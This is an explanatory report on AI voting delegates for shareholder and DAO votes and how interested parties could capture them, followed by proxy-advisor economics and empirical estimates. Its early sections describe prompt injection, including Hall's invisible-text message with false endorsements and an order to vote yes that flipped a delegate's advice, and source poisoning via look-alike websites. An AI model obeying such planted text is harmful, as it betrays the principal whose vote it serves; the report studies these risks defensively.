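# Protecting AI voting delegates from influence by interested parties

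## What an AI voting delegate is and how one can be captured

An AI voting delegate is an AI system that recommends how a person or institution should vote, or casts the vote for them. That person or institution is the principal, whose interests the delegate should serve. Large asset managers have begun to use such systems for shareholder votes, and developers are building them for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose crypto token holders run them by voting. Many ordinary voters do something similar when they ask a chatbot about a ballot measure.

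An interested party is anyone, such as a company, an activist investor or a political campaign, who gains from a particular result and tries to sway the delegate. A delegate is captured when its advice or votes serve an interested party instead of the principal. Shareholder voting is the natural place to study capture because shareholders have relied on intermediaries for decades and much of the paperwork is public.

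### One vote, from proxy statement to ballot

On December 5, 2025, Microsoft's shareholders voted on whether the company should publish a report on its human rights due diligence, the checks it uses to try to catch customers who violate human rights with its AI and cloud products. The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, filed the request with several dozen co-filers. A shareholder proposal is a resolution that a shareholder, rather than management, puts to a vote, and the issuer is the company whose shareholders are voting. The filers' campaign document, *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, put their combined holdings at a little over $80 million, a tiny fraction of a company worth trillions, so they needed other shareholders' votes.

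Most shareholders never attend a company meeting. They vote by proxy, meaning through someone else or by advance instruction, using a document the issuer sends out beforehand. Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) printed the request for a due diligence report as Proposal 9, followed by the filers' argument and the board's reply. The filers cited reports that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology in attacks on Palestinian civilians, and noted that Microsoft had admitted it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers. The board called the extra report redundant because the company already carried out and disclosed such due diligence and outside assessors reviewed it. The board added that Microsoft had disabled some Israeli Ministry of Defense subscriptions in September. Each share carried one vote, and the proposal would pass if votes for it exceeded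 votes against.

There were 7.43 billion shares but only 76,483 holders of record, since brokers and banks hold stock in their own names for millions of customers. A customer with Microsoft shares in a brokerage account can instruct the broker how to vote. Someone who saves through a mutual fund usually has no ballot at all: the fund owns the shares and its manager votes them. (Some funds now offer pass-through voting, in which the fund's investors choose how its shares are voted, often from a menu of policies.)

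Since 2003, American rules have required managers registered as investment advisers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to have written policies for voting in their clients' best interests, and mutual funds to publish their votes (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026, *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors*). But a manager may hold shares in thousands of companies, and studying every ballot in-house costs more than most are willing to spend. So managers turn to proxy advisors, firms that sell voting research and recommendations to shareholders. The two largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, hold more than 90 percent of the American market.

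GeekWire reported that ISS recommended voting for Proposal 9 and Glass Lewis recommended voting against it. Glass Lewis made its recommendation on November 25 and ISS on November 30, five days before the meeting, according to a timeline from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL, 2025), whose affiliate JLens campaigned against the proposal. A fund manager could read both recommendations and decide how to vote. It could also have given its advisor a custom policy, a set of voting rules written by or for that one investor, which the advisor applies on its behalf. Or it could be robo-voting, which means casting votes automatically as the advisor recommends, without reviewing them.

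An AI system can fill any of these roles. A small shareholder can paste the proxy statement into a chatbot. A fund manager can replace the outside advisor with its own software, as JPMorgan and Wells Fargo announced in early 2026 that they would. A proxy advisor can use a model to draft the research it sells. Whether a person or an AI fills in a Microsoft ballot, it goes to Broadridge Financial Services, the independent inspector that the company's proxy statement names to count the votes.

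Microsoft (2025) reported 1.34 billion shares for the proposal and 3.74 billion against, or 26.34 percent support. About 1.2 billion shares would have had to switch sides for it to pass. Brokers held a further 1.14 billion shares whose owners had sent no instructions, and those shares do not count on a shareholder proposal. If AI delegates had voted all of them in favor, support would have risen to about 40 percent. The proposal would still have failed, but the increase gives an idea of how much voting power goes unused because nobody reads the proposals.

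A proposal's supporters can also benefit from a vote they lose. The same request, from filers who now hold more than $300 million in shares, is back on Microsoft's ballot as Proposal 5, with a vote due on December 8, 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a campaign filing in favor of the proposal, cites last year's result of "over 26%" as a reason to take it seriously. An interested party that could gain a few points by influencing a delegate would therefore have a reason to try even with no hope of winning.

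### Three degrees of delegation

The delegates in this report run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from a large amount of text to produce a fitting continuation of whatever text they receive. The operator steers the model with instructions, often called a system prompt, that come before every request and specify whom the delegate works for and what principles it should apply. The model also receives the ballot and any other documents as text, and it does not always distinguish instructions from material it is only meant to read.

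How much the principal hands over varies, and it is useful to separate summarizing, recommending and casting.

A system that only summarizes is not quite a delegate under the definition above, since it offers no view on the vote, but it still controls what the principal sees. A summary could fairly describe Microsoft's Proposal 9 as a request for a report on whether the company's human rights checks work. It could also describe the proposal as a request for a report the board considers redundant, backed by activists who object to the company's Israeli contracts. Neither description is false, and a busy shareholder might well vote differently depending on which they read.

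A delegate can go further and recommend how to vote, much as proxy advisors do. In its report on Microsoft's previous annual meeting, Glass Lewis (2024) listed the board's recommendation on each item beside its own, with a short reason where they differed. The board opposed a proposal about the risks of developing military weapons, while Glass Lewis supported it, arguing that more disclosure could help shareholders understand the financial and reputational risks. An AI delegate can produce the same kind of table for one person, based on that person's values.

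With casting, the delegate submits the vote without anyone having to review it first. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes the most far-reaching version, in which every citizen has an AI agent that votes on each piece of legislation. The citizen would decide how much freedom the agent has and when to step in. Microsoft shareholders have a similar right, because they can revoke a proxy at any time before the vote at the meeting, but it is useful only to those who check how their delegate has voted.

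Whether a delegate only recommends votes or effectively casts them depends more on the principal's habits than on the software. An investor who approves every recommendation unread has handed over the vote, whatever the contract says. Robo-voting worked this way long before language models. Review is the last chance to notice that the delegate has been captured, but it is a weak check if the reviewer sees only the recommendation and a paragraph of reasons, because a captured delegate can supply both.

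### Five points of entry

An interested party can try to influence a delegate through the ballot text, the other sources the delegate reads, its instructions or voting policy, the firm that builds or runs it, or the principal's stated preferences.

Interested parties write the ballot text. In Proposal 9, the request took one sentence and the rest was argument. The 2026 version, as published by the faith-based justice group IPJC (2026), makes the same request but replaces the passage about Chinese start-ups with one about American immigration enforcement. This is all open advocacy. The problem begins with prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction.

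In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes trying this on a personal delegate. Hall wrote out a philosophy of corporate governance with the help of Anthropic's Claude, then asked the delegate about a proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems (Hall does not give its number, but it closely resembles Proposal 9). The delegate advised voting no, which was Hall's own view. Hall then added a message to AI proxy advisors in invisible characters. It contained claims that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street supported the proposal and that ISS and Glass Lewis recommended it, followed by an order to vote for it. The delegate changed its advice to yes. If this was Proposal 9, ISS had in fact recommended it, but Glass Lewis had not.

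One person ran this demonstration, with a model from late 2025, and Hall gives no success rate. Hall also notes that advanced models often spot this kind of hidden text and object to it. The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but it provides little evidence of how often it would work against a well-defended system today.

The delegate's other sources are more exposed to manipulation because anyone can add to them. In the month before the 2025 meeting, Microsoft (2025) filed a supplement to its proxy statement describing new due diligence steps, and JLens filed its case against the proposal with the SEC a day later. A delegate that looked for background would probably have found both. Suppose a campaign then sets up a dozen seemingly independent websites, all repeating that Microsoft's largest investors already support the proposal. A delegate that treats repetition as confirmation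 would pass the claim on. Lavi sees this as a persistent weakness of citizens' delegates, which must get their information mainly from digital media, and suggests that citizens might choose the sources when setting up their delegates.

Instructions and voting policies influence more votes than any single document because they apply to every ballot. When Hall built a second delegate to imitate ISS, small wording changes, such as stressing "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability", noticeably shifted how often it agreed with the real firm. A business lobby might, for example, persuade a pension fund's consultant to add a routine-looking line to the fund's custom policy, telling the delegate to oppose any request for a report that overlaps with existing disclosure. Microsoft's board made the same argument against Proposal 9, and the fund's delegate would now apply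 it at every company in the portfolio.

The firm behind the delegate may have interests of its own. ISS, for example, sells voting recommendations to investors and consulting to the corporations whose ballots it assesses. Lux and colleagues note that the SEC acknowledged as early as 2010 that a corporation might buy the consulting in the hope of a more favorable recommendation. ISS replies that a firewall separates the two businesses. AI involves more companies, because the firm that sells the delegate may rent its model from one supplier and its computing from another. If a delegate hosted on Microsoft's cloud advised on a shareholder proposal about that cloud, Microsoft would be both the delegate's supplier and the company holding the vote. A principal would want to know about that relationship, even though it would not prove interference.

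The last way to capture a delegate is to influence its principal. A delegate has to learn what its principal wants, usually from a questionnaire or a written statement of values, and most people have no settled view on topics like human rights reporting by software companies. A campaign could offer them a short statement with a friendly title to paste into the voting assistant, and that statement would decide the next ten votes. Because the delegate would faithfully follow the statement, its votes would match the principal's stated preferences, and tests of whether a delegate obeys its principal would not detect the influence.

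### Persuasion, capture, error and bias

Much of the influence interested parties have on voters is legitimate, and a delegate that ignored all of those parties would be useless. Both Microsoft and the filers of Proposal 9 knew things about the company that shareholders needed to hear. A delegate has been captured, rather than persuaded, if its principal would reject the advice if they knew how it was produced.

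If a delegate leaned towards Proposal 9 but changed its advice after reading Microsoft's November supplement, Microsoft would have got the change it wanted. Most principals would still have no complaint, because the company put relevant facts on the public record under its own name and the delegate weighed them. But no shareholder would knowingly accept advice that depended on the hidden message in Hall's trial, which was an invisible order from a stranger.

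Text can capture a delegate even when it isn't hidden. In another trial, Hall took a proposal asking Disney for a quantitative report on its diversity programs and added a visible section, presented as a framework for evaluating the proposal. The section described the topic as a priority for institutional investors and said that major asset managers had publicly backed the ideas. The delegate modeled on ISS switched from against to for. A principal would reject the advice on learning that it rested on an endorsement the experimenter had typed in.

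The test is harder to apply to financial conflicts of interest. Some investors know that ISS sells consulting to issuers and buy its research anyway, because they think the firewall is good enough or the research is worth the risk. Others would refuse to buy it. Principals can reasonably answer differently, because the vote is theirs. But an investor who knows about the business model and accepts it has not thereby agreed to accept a recommendation that a consulting fee actually changed.

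"Knowing how the advice was produced" means knowing which documents changed the advice, who wrote the instructions and who was paying whom. It does not require following a language model's internal arithmetic, which nobody can do in full. Where a campaign has supplied the principal's preferences, the principal may approve of the advice precisely because it fits them. The question is then whether the principal would keep those preferences after learning who drafted them and what the draft left out. Many people would. Voters knowingly take guidance from churches, unions and newspapers, and a delegate that carries out that guidance is not captured.

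Capture is also different from error. Microsoft's 2025 ballot had two human rights proposals next to each other, one about data centers in countries with poor records and one about due diligence. A delegate might mix them up, giving the principal a bad vote that nobody arranged. Disagreement between advisors also doesn't prove that either is captured. ISS and Glass Lewis read the same proxy statement and took opposite sides on a question on which reasonable investors differ.

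Bias is a consistent tendency to favor one side, and it can exist without any interested party causing it. A model might favor requests for disclosure because the writing it was trained on tends to treat transparency as good. Activists would then benefit at every meeting without having done anything to influence the delegate. The principal is no better off than if the delegate had been captured, but the remedy is different. Someone can run the delegate on a few hundred past proposals, measure the bias and correct the instructions. That test could easily miss capture, because an interested party can interfere with only the one ballot that matters to it. Bias can also make capture easier. Once a company or a campaign discovers that a widely used delegate favors anything described as transparency, it can steer votes by describing its own proposal that way.

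## Economic theory of why shared voting advisors attract influence

An interested party gains little from capturing a delegate that serves one small shareholder, but much more from capturing an advisor that hundreds of shareholders rely on. Economists have studied why shareholders come to share an advisor and how the advisor's own business can distort its advice, mostly in the case of proxy advisors.

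### Why small owners delegate

Suppose a fund owns 0.1 percent of a company, and a proposal would add $20 million to the company's value. The fund's part of that gain is $20,000. If studying the proposal costs $5,000, the work pays only when the fund's vote has at least a one in four chance of deciding the result, which it almost never has. The fund bears the whole cost of the research, while the other owners collect 99.9 percent of the benefit. Each of them faces a similar calculation and would rather leave the research to someone else.

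The problem grows with the size of the portfolio. Vanguard reported voting on 184,521 items at 13,490 companies in 2022 (Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu, 2025, *Shareholder Democracy and the Market for Voting Advice*). In the paper's sample of almost 490,000 corporate votes from 2003 to 2018, only 2.7 percent had a winning margin below 5 percent.

A proxy advisor can study a ballot once and sell the result to many clients. These economies of scale favor a few large firms. *The proxy advisory industry* (Shu, 2024) estimates that ISS advised on 48 percent of mutual fund assets under advice in 2021 and Glass Lewis on 42 percent.

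### How bought advice crowds out research

Buying advice is sensible for each shareholder, but it can make the group's decisions worse. *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019) models shareholders voting on a proposal that could help or harm their company. Each shareholder can pay for private research, buy the advisor's recommendation, do both or stay uninformed. The monopoly advisor sets its fee to maximize profit. Nobody has a conflict of interest, and every shareholder wants the company's value to rise.

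A shareholder's vote changes the result only when the others split evenly. In the simplest case, where the others either follow the advisor or know nothing, an even split gives no information about whether the advisor is right. So if the advisor's recommendation and private research cost the same, the shareholder picks the more accurate one, however slight the difference and however many others have already picked it. But when the advisor is wrong, all its followers make the same mistake, whereas the mistakes of shareholders who do their own research differ and tend to cancel out in a vote.

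Malenko and Malenko (2016), the working version of *Proxy Advisory Firms*, gives an example with 35 shareholders. Private research is right 65 percent of the time and costs 1.5 percent of what each shareholder has at stake. Without an advisor, each shareholder has a 44.5 percent chance of doing the research, and the majority decides correctly about 79 percent of the time. An advisor that is right 75 percent of the time sets its fee just low enough that nobody does private research. About a fifth of the shareholders buy the recommendation, the rest vote at random, and the majority is right only about 70 percent of the time. In this example, the advisor improves decisions only if it is right more than 92 percent of the time. If private research costs half as much, even a perfect advisor makes decisions worse, because it earns more by selling to a few shareholders at a high fee than by selling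 to everyone.

Real institutions rarely vote at random, so the exact thresholds don't mean much. The harm also depends on shareholders doing research that the advice could crowd out. Calluzzo and Dudley (2019), in *The real effects of proxy advisors on the firm*, tested this by measuring how much of each company's stock belonged to mutual funds that had usually voted with ISS. At the companies with the fewest large shareholders, where hardly anyone would have done research, a one-standard-deviation rise in that measure was associated with a 7.4 percent higher Tobin's Q, a ratio of market value to the cost of a company's assets. At companies with large institutional holders, they found signs of a loss, but its strength varied with the statistical method, so the evidence for the benefit is stronger than the evidence for the harm.

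### Hypothetical example: 101 voters and one misleading document

In that model nobody causes the mistakes deliberately, but shared mistakes matter more when somebody is trying to cause them. Suppose 101 people vote on a proposal that all of them would reject if they understood it, and its sponsor publishes a misleading document. Each voter reads the document independently and has a 0.2 probability of being fooled. On average the document fools about 20 people. The sponsor needs 51, and the chance of fooling that many is less than one in 100 billion.

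Now suppose all 101 voters rely on the same AI model, and the document misleads the model with probability 0.2. Each voter is as likely to be wrong as before, but the chance of a false majority rises to 20 percent.

A shared model helps the sponsor even when only some voters use it. Suppose 31 voters rely on one model and the other 70 judge for themselves. If the document fools the model, the sponsor needs to fool only 20 of the other 70. The overall chance of a false majority is then about 1 percent, which is more than a billion times larger than with 101 independent readers.

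The independent case is an instance of the Condorcet jury theorem, which says that majorities become more reliable as groups grow, provided that voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026). Spreading voters across several AI companies may restore less independence than it seems to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect match.

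That range probably overstates how alike the models are, because an event that surprises everyone pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that two unrelated models will agree more than a simple baseline predicts if both fail on the hard questions. Forecasting errors are also only indirect evidence about which models a deliberately misleading document would fool.

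### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) explains why small groups can win policies that cost the public more than the groups gain. Stigler used the example of American limits on oil imports, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. He thought informed voters would reject the limits if asked directly. But each consumer lost too little to make learning about the policy worthwhile, while the industry had enough at stake to offer politicians votes and resources in return. Stigler took from Mancur Olson the idea that compact groups organize more easily than scattered ones, as ProMarket (2021) recounts. The article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although it never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

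The same logic applies to advice on an executive pay plan. The executives may gain millions from a favorable recommendation, while a client fund may lose a few thousand dollars from a slanted one and would have to spend more than that to discover the slant. The fund bought advice because researching the vote itself would cost more than it was worth, and the same is true of checking the advice.

A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article, and his statistics on which occupations won licensing laws were weak. They did suggest, though, that organized opponents make influence harder to gain. Veterinarians, unlike barbers or nurses, sold to one well-defined group, livestock farmers, and states with more livestock relative to their rural population tended to license veterinarians later. Shareholder votes often have organized opponents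 too. On Proposal 9, both Microsoft and the filers campaigned hard. An advisor's clients can also leave, unlike the subjects of a regulator, but they have few alternatives because two firms hold most of the market.

### Slanted advice without a lobbyist

An advisor can have a slant even if no outsider has influenced it. In a model by Câmara and colleagues, whose paper replaced an earlier one by Matsusaka and Shu, the slant comes from the advisor's clients. Each proposal has a financial return and a social return, such as lower carbon emissions. Funds differ in θ, the weight they give the social return, and in λ, how much they care about having a voting record that expresses their values. The advisor recommends a yes or no vote on each proposal, using its own weight α for the social return. A fund pays more for advice when α is closer to its θ and when it cares more about its voting record.

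A monopoly advisor earns most by setting

α = E[θ] + cov(λ, θ) / E[λ].

E denotes an average across funds, and the covariance is positive when the socially minded funds are also the ones that care most about their records. This makes α an average weighted toward the clients that care most.

Suppose an advisor serves 100 funds of equal size. Ninety give social returns a weight of 10 percent and have a λ of 1. The other ten give them a weight of 90 percent and have a λ of 5, perhaps because they advertise their votes to customers. The advisor then sets α at 39 percent, although nine clients in ten want 10 percent. Câmara and colleagues do not model outside campaigns, but their formula implies that a campaign could raise α without anyone contacting the advisor. If activists doubled λ for those ten funds by publicizing their votes, α would rise to 52 percent.

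Competition does not reliably correct this. Two competing advisors tailor their advice to different parts of the market. This brings the average fund's advice closer to its preferences, but the fund in the middle, whose vote decides the result, can get worse advice than a monopoly would give it. The outcome approaches what fully informed shareholders would choose only when there are many advisors.

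Malenko, Malenko and Spatt (2021), in *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice*, identify a different motive, which is to make votes close so that the advisor's research is worth buying. In their model, the advisor knows whether a proposal is good, issues a public recommendation and sells a detailed report. Shareholders care only about the result, so the report is worth buying only if the vote might be close. Suppose 80 of 100 board candidates are good. Without advice, shareholders would elect nearly all 100 by wide margins. If few shareholders buy the report, the advisor's best policy is to oppose all 20 bad candidates and about 20 of the good ones. A candidate the advisor opposes is then about equally likely to be good or bad, so shareholders who see only the recommendation split their votes, which makes the report more valuable.

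The report itself stays accurate because subscribers pay for accuracy. A rule announced in advance, such as ISS's guideline against directors who sit on more than five boards, lets the advisor oppose a good candidate without saying anything false in the report. The advisor has no motive to do this when the vote would be close anyway, either because opinion is evenly split or because many investors oppose the proposal for ideological reasons.

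Shareholders in the model by Malenko and colleagues care only about results, while those in the model by Câmara and colleagues care about their voting records and never expect to decide a vote. Close votes are rare, which fits the second assumption better for routine ballots, but the advisor in the first model is trying to make votes close. If it succeeds, an interested party needs only a little influence to decide the result.

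### When influence pays

An interested party has an incentive to try to influence an advisor when the increase in the chance of its desired result, multiplied by the value of that result to the party, exceeds the cost of the attempt. That cost includes any penalty or embarrassment if the attempt is discovered.

A shared advisor increases the chance that influencing one party will change the outcome of a vote. Suppose an advisor's clients hold 20 percent of the votes at a company, and 60 percent of those votes follow its recommendation. If the advisor changes its recommendation from for to against, it moves 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, or 12 percent of all votes. A proposal that would have passed by 56 to 44 now fails by 44 to 56. These percentages are hypothetical, and the example assumes that no other voters react.

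The margin changes by 24 points, because each vote that switches leaves one side and joins the other. A party that could move only 2.5 percent of votes could change only results with margins under 5 points, which Câmara and colleagues counted in 2.7 percent of elections. Through the advisor, a party could change many more results.

Suppose the executives value winning at $10 million. They think an attempt to influence the advisor has a 10 percent chance of flipping its recommendation, and a flip would have a 30 percent chance of changing the result. The attempt therefore raises their chance of winning by 3 percentage points, which is worth $300,000 to them, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

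The same 12 points would have raised support for Microsoft's Proposal 9 only from 26 percent to 38, but a party that benefits from a stronger losing vote should count that gain too. Changing an advisor's general policy can be worthwhile even when no single vote would justify the effort, because the party makes the effort once and the policy affects many votes.

### What changes with AI delegates

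None of these models of proxy advice includes an outsider who tries to deceive the advisor. In Malenko and Malenko, the advisor is equally accurate on every ballot. A manipulated delegate would be least accurate on the ballots where somebody had the most to gain, and clients who judged it by its average record could easily miss this.

AI also brings the cost of reading one more proxy statement close to zero. In the crowding-out model, very cheap private research helps because everyone does it and their mistakes cancel out. But shareholders who all run the same AI model get the same signal, so their mistakes don't cancel out, even if each thinks of it as their own research. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with a general form of this result, that a shared scoring rule can look best to each person using it yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent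 judges would.

AI delegates also make trial runs cheap. A company that lobbies a proxy advisor gets few attempts, and the analysts remember them. Someone with access to the model behind an AI delegate can test different wordings in private. If each wording has a 1 percent chance of working, independently of the others, 300 attempts give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works. Testing raises the chance of success and lowers its cost. The trials are less useful if the real delegate has private instructions, uses different sources or runs on a newer version of the model.

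Easy customization could reduce the number of votes that depend on the same advice. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) found that about 80 percent of the funds that Glass Lewis advised received custom recommendations, which differed from the standard ones on more than 20 percent of ballots. An advisor's market share therefore overstates how many votes a single change of advice would move. Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would stop issuing standard recommendations, and AI can make a custom policy affordable for a small investor.

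Customization also affects which meetings get investors' attention. Hu and colleagues found that, among funds that cast a similar share of their votes by hand, those with custom policies cast more of those votes at contentious meetings, where influence is most likely to be worthwhile. Within a fund family, however, funds with custom policies voted by hand less often overall.

Custom policies mostly change the values a delegate applies, but delegates may still interpret the facts the same way. A hundred investors could give one AI model a hundred different policies. If the model accepts a false claim that BlackRock supports a proposal, that claim can enter all hundred analyses. It wouldn't affect votes that the investors' policies had already settled, but delegates whose policies give weight to other shareholders' views could all make the same mistake.

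## How far proxy advisors move votes, and who follows them automatically

An interested party that captures a proxy advisor gains only the votes that the advisor's recommendation can move. The main published estimates for ISS range from about 6 to about 25 percent of a company's votes. Most of the evidence comes from votes cast between 2005 and 2021.

### Agreement and influence

Suppose a director has skipped half of the board's meetings. The proxy advisor ISS recommends voting against the director, and 20 percent of the votes are against. Some of the shareholders who cast those votes followed ISS. Others read about the absences in the proxy statement and would have opposed the director anyway. The vote total doesn't show how many shareholders were in each group, so recommendations and votes could be strongly correlated even if the advisor changes very few votes. ISS made this argument in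 its own defense in 2012, attributing the correlation to principles it shared with many investors.

To measure influence, researchers need recommendations that differ for some reason unrelated to the merits of the proposal.

### Executive pay votes on either side of an ISS cutoff

Malenko and Shen (2016) found such a reason in ISS's guidelines for 2010 and 2011. They studied say-on-pay votes, in which shareholders approve or reject executive pay. These votes became mandatory for many American companies in 2011. ISS first screened companies by comparing their total shareholder return, which combines share price growth with reinvested dividends, with the industry median over one year and over three years. Companies below the median on both measures received an in-depth review of their pay, while the others were likely to get a positive recommendation without one.

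Two companies might both trail their industry over one year, while over three years one beats the median by half a point and the other misses it by half a point. That small difference doesn't suggest that the second company pays its executives less sensibly. Neither company could easily have aimed to land just above the median, because the median depends on the returns of every company in the industry on a particular day. But only the second company's pay plan gets a close review, which makes it more likely that something to oppose will turn up.

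A regression discontinuity design compares cases just either side of an arbitrary line. Malenko and Shen collected 2,020 say-on-pay votes, nearly all from 2011, and concentrated on the 403 within 5 percentage points of the line. ISS opposed about 10 percent of pay plans just above the line and about 25 percent just below it.

The size of the effect comes from a division. On Malenko and Shen's graphs, companies just below the line were about 20 points more likely to get a negative recommendation, and their average support was about 5 points lower. Most companies near the line would have got the same recommendation on either side of it, so the extra negative recommendations have to account for the whole drop in support:

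5 / 0.20 = 25 percentage points per negative recommendation.

The full statistical model puts the jump in negative recommendations at 15 points instead of 20, and still gives an effect of about 25.

Malenko and Shen also checked for the drop where it should not appear. In 2012, after ISS had abandoned the rule, support did not change abruptly at the cutoff. Votes on the directors who set executive pay did not change abruptly there either, and companies on either side of it had similar pay and finances.

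A 25-point drop in support seldom defeats a pay plan, and only 29 of the 256 plans that ISS opposed failed. But companies take opposition of 20 or 30 percent as a warning. Malenko and Shen cite research in which more than 70 percent of American companies with at least 30 percent opposition later changed their pay policies.

The estimate is less precise than it looks. Malenko and Shen report it as statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and they would normally have mentioned it if the result also passed the stricter 1 percent test. If it did not, the margin of error is at least 19 points in either direction, and the true effect near the cutoff could be 10 points or 40.

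A simple comparison of averages gives nearly the same number. Support was 93.2 percent when ISS was in favor and 68.9 percent when it was against, a gap of 24.3 points. This is surprising, because the raw gap should be larger than the causal effect if ISS and shareholders were reacting separately to the same faults. Malenko and Shen suggest that large shareholders study the particular company while ISS applies general rules, so their judgments have little to do with each other. But the estimate has a wide margin of error, so the match could be partly luck. *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* also warns against applying the estimate automatically to other kinds of proposals, companies far from the cutoff or years after 2011.

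### Director elections in 2005 and 2006

*The Power of Proxy Advisors* (Choi, Fisch and Kahan, 2010) concluded that ISS moved far fewer votes. The study covered about 16,000 director candidates in uncontested elections at large and medium-sized American companies. Candidates whom ISS opposed received an average of 20.3 percentage points less support than those it favored. The gap for Glass Lewis was 6.2 points.

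Choi and colleagues then adjusted for faults that shareholders could have seen for themselves, such as poor attendance, weak stock returns or a board that had ignored a successful shareholder proposal. This cut the ISS gap to about 13 points at the median. They treat this figure as an upper limit, because ISS and shareholders both know about problems that don't appear in any database.

To get closer to the true effect, they used individual shareholders as a stand-in for how institutions would have voted without ISS. Individuals rarely see proxy advice, yet their estimated support was 7.0 points lower when ISS opposed a candidate. Institutions' support was 17.7 points lower. If the 7.0 points reflect faults visible to everyone, ISS can claim only the difference. Institutions held 60 percent of the shares, so its effect on the total was

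(17.7 − 7.0) × 0.60 = 6.4 percent of all votes.

Taking their tests together, Choi and colleagues settled on a range of 6 to 10 percent.

The method assumes that, without proxy advisors, institutions would react to a director's faults as individuals do. A fund with professional staff may notice more, in which case some of the difference is the fund's own judgment and the estimate is too high. Broker votes also inflate the estimate. Brokers at the time could vote the shares of customers who sent no instructions, and they usually supported management. These votes made up about 19 percent of the total, and Choi and colleagues had to count many of them as individuals' votes, which made individuals look less critical than they were. The estimate would be too low if funds without advisors would have paid less attention than individuals.

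Later data support the idea that individuals react to a company's problems without an advisor. In *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process*, Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2021) used nearly complete American ownership and voting records for 2015 to 2017. Retail shareholders, meaning people who own shares directly, used their votes to punish the management of poorly performing companies. However, those who voted tended to own more stock, so they may not resemble the average individual shareholder or a fund that votes on everything.

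### Why the estimates differ

The type of vote may explain part of the gap between 25 percent and 6 to 10 percent. Shareholders can easily see that a director missed meetings, but a pay plan is harder to judge, so they may rely more on an advisor. This can't be the whole explanation, because Malenko and Shen cite a study by Bach and Metzger that used a different causal method on director recommendations and also found 25 percent.

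The years studied also matter, though probably less. Broker votes diluted any effect that ISS had in 2005 and 2006, and stock exchange rules have since ended them for director elections. Excluding those votes would raise the 6 to 10 percent estimate only to about 7 to 12 percent. Say-on-pay was also new to most companies in 2011, and investors may have relied more on advice while they formed their own views.

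Differences in method probably explain much of the rest. Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch studied pay votes from the same years as Malenko and Shen, but they compared large shareholders with small ones and could only narrow the effect of ISS to between 5.7 and 25 percent. The cutoff design also measures the effect of the extra negative recommendations, which went to companies where ISS found a problem only because it looked closely. Most shareholders had probably not looked that closely. The director study averages over all of ISS's negative recommendations, including those against candidates with obvious faults whom many shareholders would have rejected anyway.

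An interested party would usually try to change a recommendation that could go either way. The higher estimate may therefore better indicate what the party stands to gain, although it is less precise.

Choi and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of power that ISS can have over a fund's votes. A fund may follow ISS because it has read ISS's policies and agrees with them. ISS's power over that fund is contingent, because the fund would leave if ISS's views moved away from its own. ISS has absolute power over funds that subscribe only to satisfy a legal duty to vote and don't care what it recommends. The two kinds of fund look identical in a single election. If somebody captured ISS, the first kind would leave if it noticed, while the second would keep following ISS's recommendations.

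### Comparing an advisor's clients with other funds

Company-wide estimates don't show which investors' votes moved. Funds don't generally disclose which advisor they use, but Shu (2020) inferred it from the format of their vote filings. Mutual funds report their votes to the SEC on Form N-PX. The SEC did not prescribe a layout for the table of votes, and most funds let their voting software produce it, so each platform's tables had a recognizable style. In the filings on Apple's 2019 meeting, for example, BlackRock's wording matched the style of ISS's platform, and Putnam's matched that of Glass Lewis.

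With this method, Shu matched 134 fund families to ISS and 27 to Glass Lewis for 2017. Measured by assets, ISS had 63 percent of the mutual fund market and Glass Lewis had 28 percent. The gap had narrowed considerably by 2021.

Knowing who an advisor's clients are lets researchers compare their votes with other funds' votes on the same director. Both groups are judging the same record, so the director's faults alone can't explain a difference between them. Shu found that ISS clients were 20 percentage points more likely than other investors to oppose a director when ISS did. For Glass Lewis, the figure was 13 points. Both figures apply only to the clients' votes, so the effect on the total vote is smaller. If ISS clients cast half the votes, a 20-point effect among them would move 10 percent of the total, which is at the top of Choi and colleagues' range.

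Funds may choose the advisor they already agree with, so Shu (2020) followed funds that changed advisors. Agreement with ISS on contentious director elections rose by 22 points after 32 fund families joined its platform and fell by 20 points after 46 families left. Some families may have switched because their views had changed, so this test doesn't fully separate the effect of ISS's advice from the funds' own preferences, but the results are consistent with the comparison between clients and other funds.

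Convenience seems to explain part of the effect. Among funds that bought advice from both firms, those that voted through ISS's software agreed with ISS 13 percentage points more often, and those that used Glass Lewis's software agreed with Glass Lewis 19 percentage points more often. A voting platform can fill in the ballot before the fund looks at it, and accepting a completed ballot takes less effort than changing it.

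Estimates quoted in political debate tend to be higher. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Shareholder Engagement* (2026) repeats a statement from a congressional hearing that clients are "over 30 percent more likely" than nonclients to follow advice against a director. That is above Shu's average, although his earlier paper estimated the ISS effect at 27 percent for 2017, up from 17 percent in 2012.

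### How many investors robo-vote

Researchers rarely know whether anyone at a fund read a ballot, so most infer robo-voting from near-perfect agreement with an advisor. Their results depend heavily on how much agreement they require.

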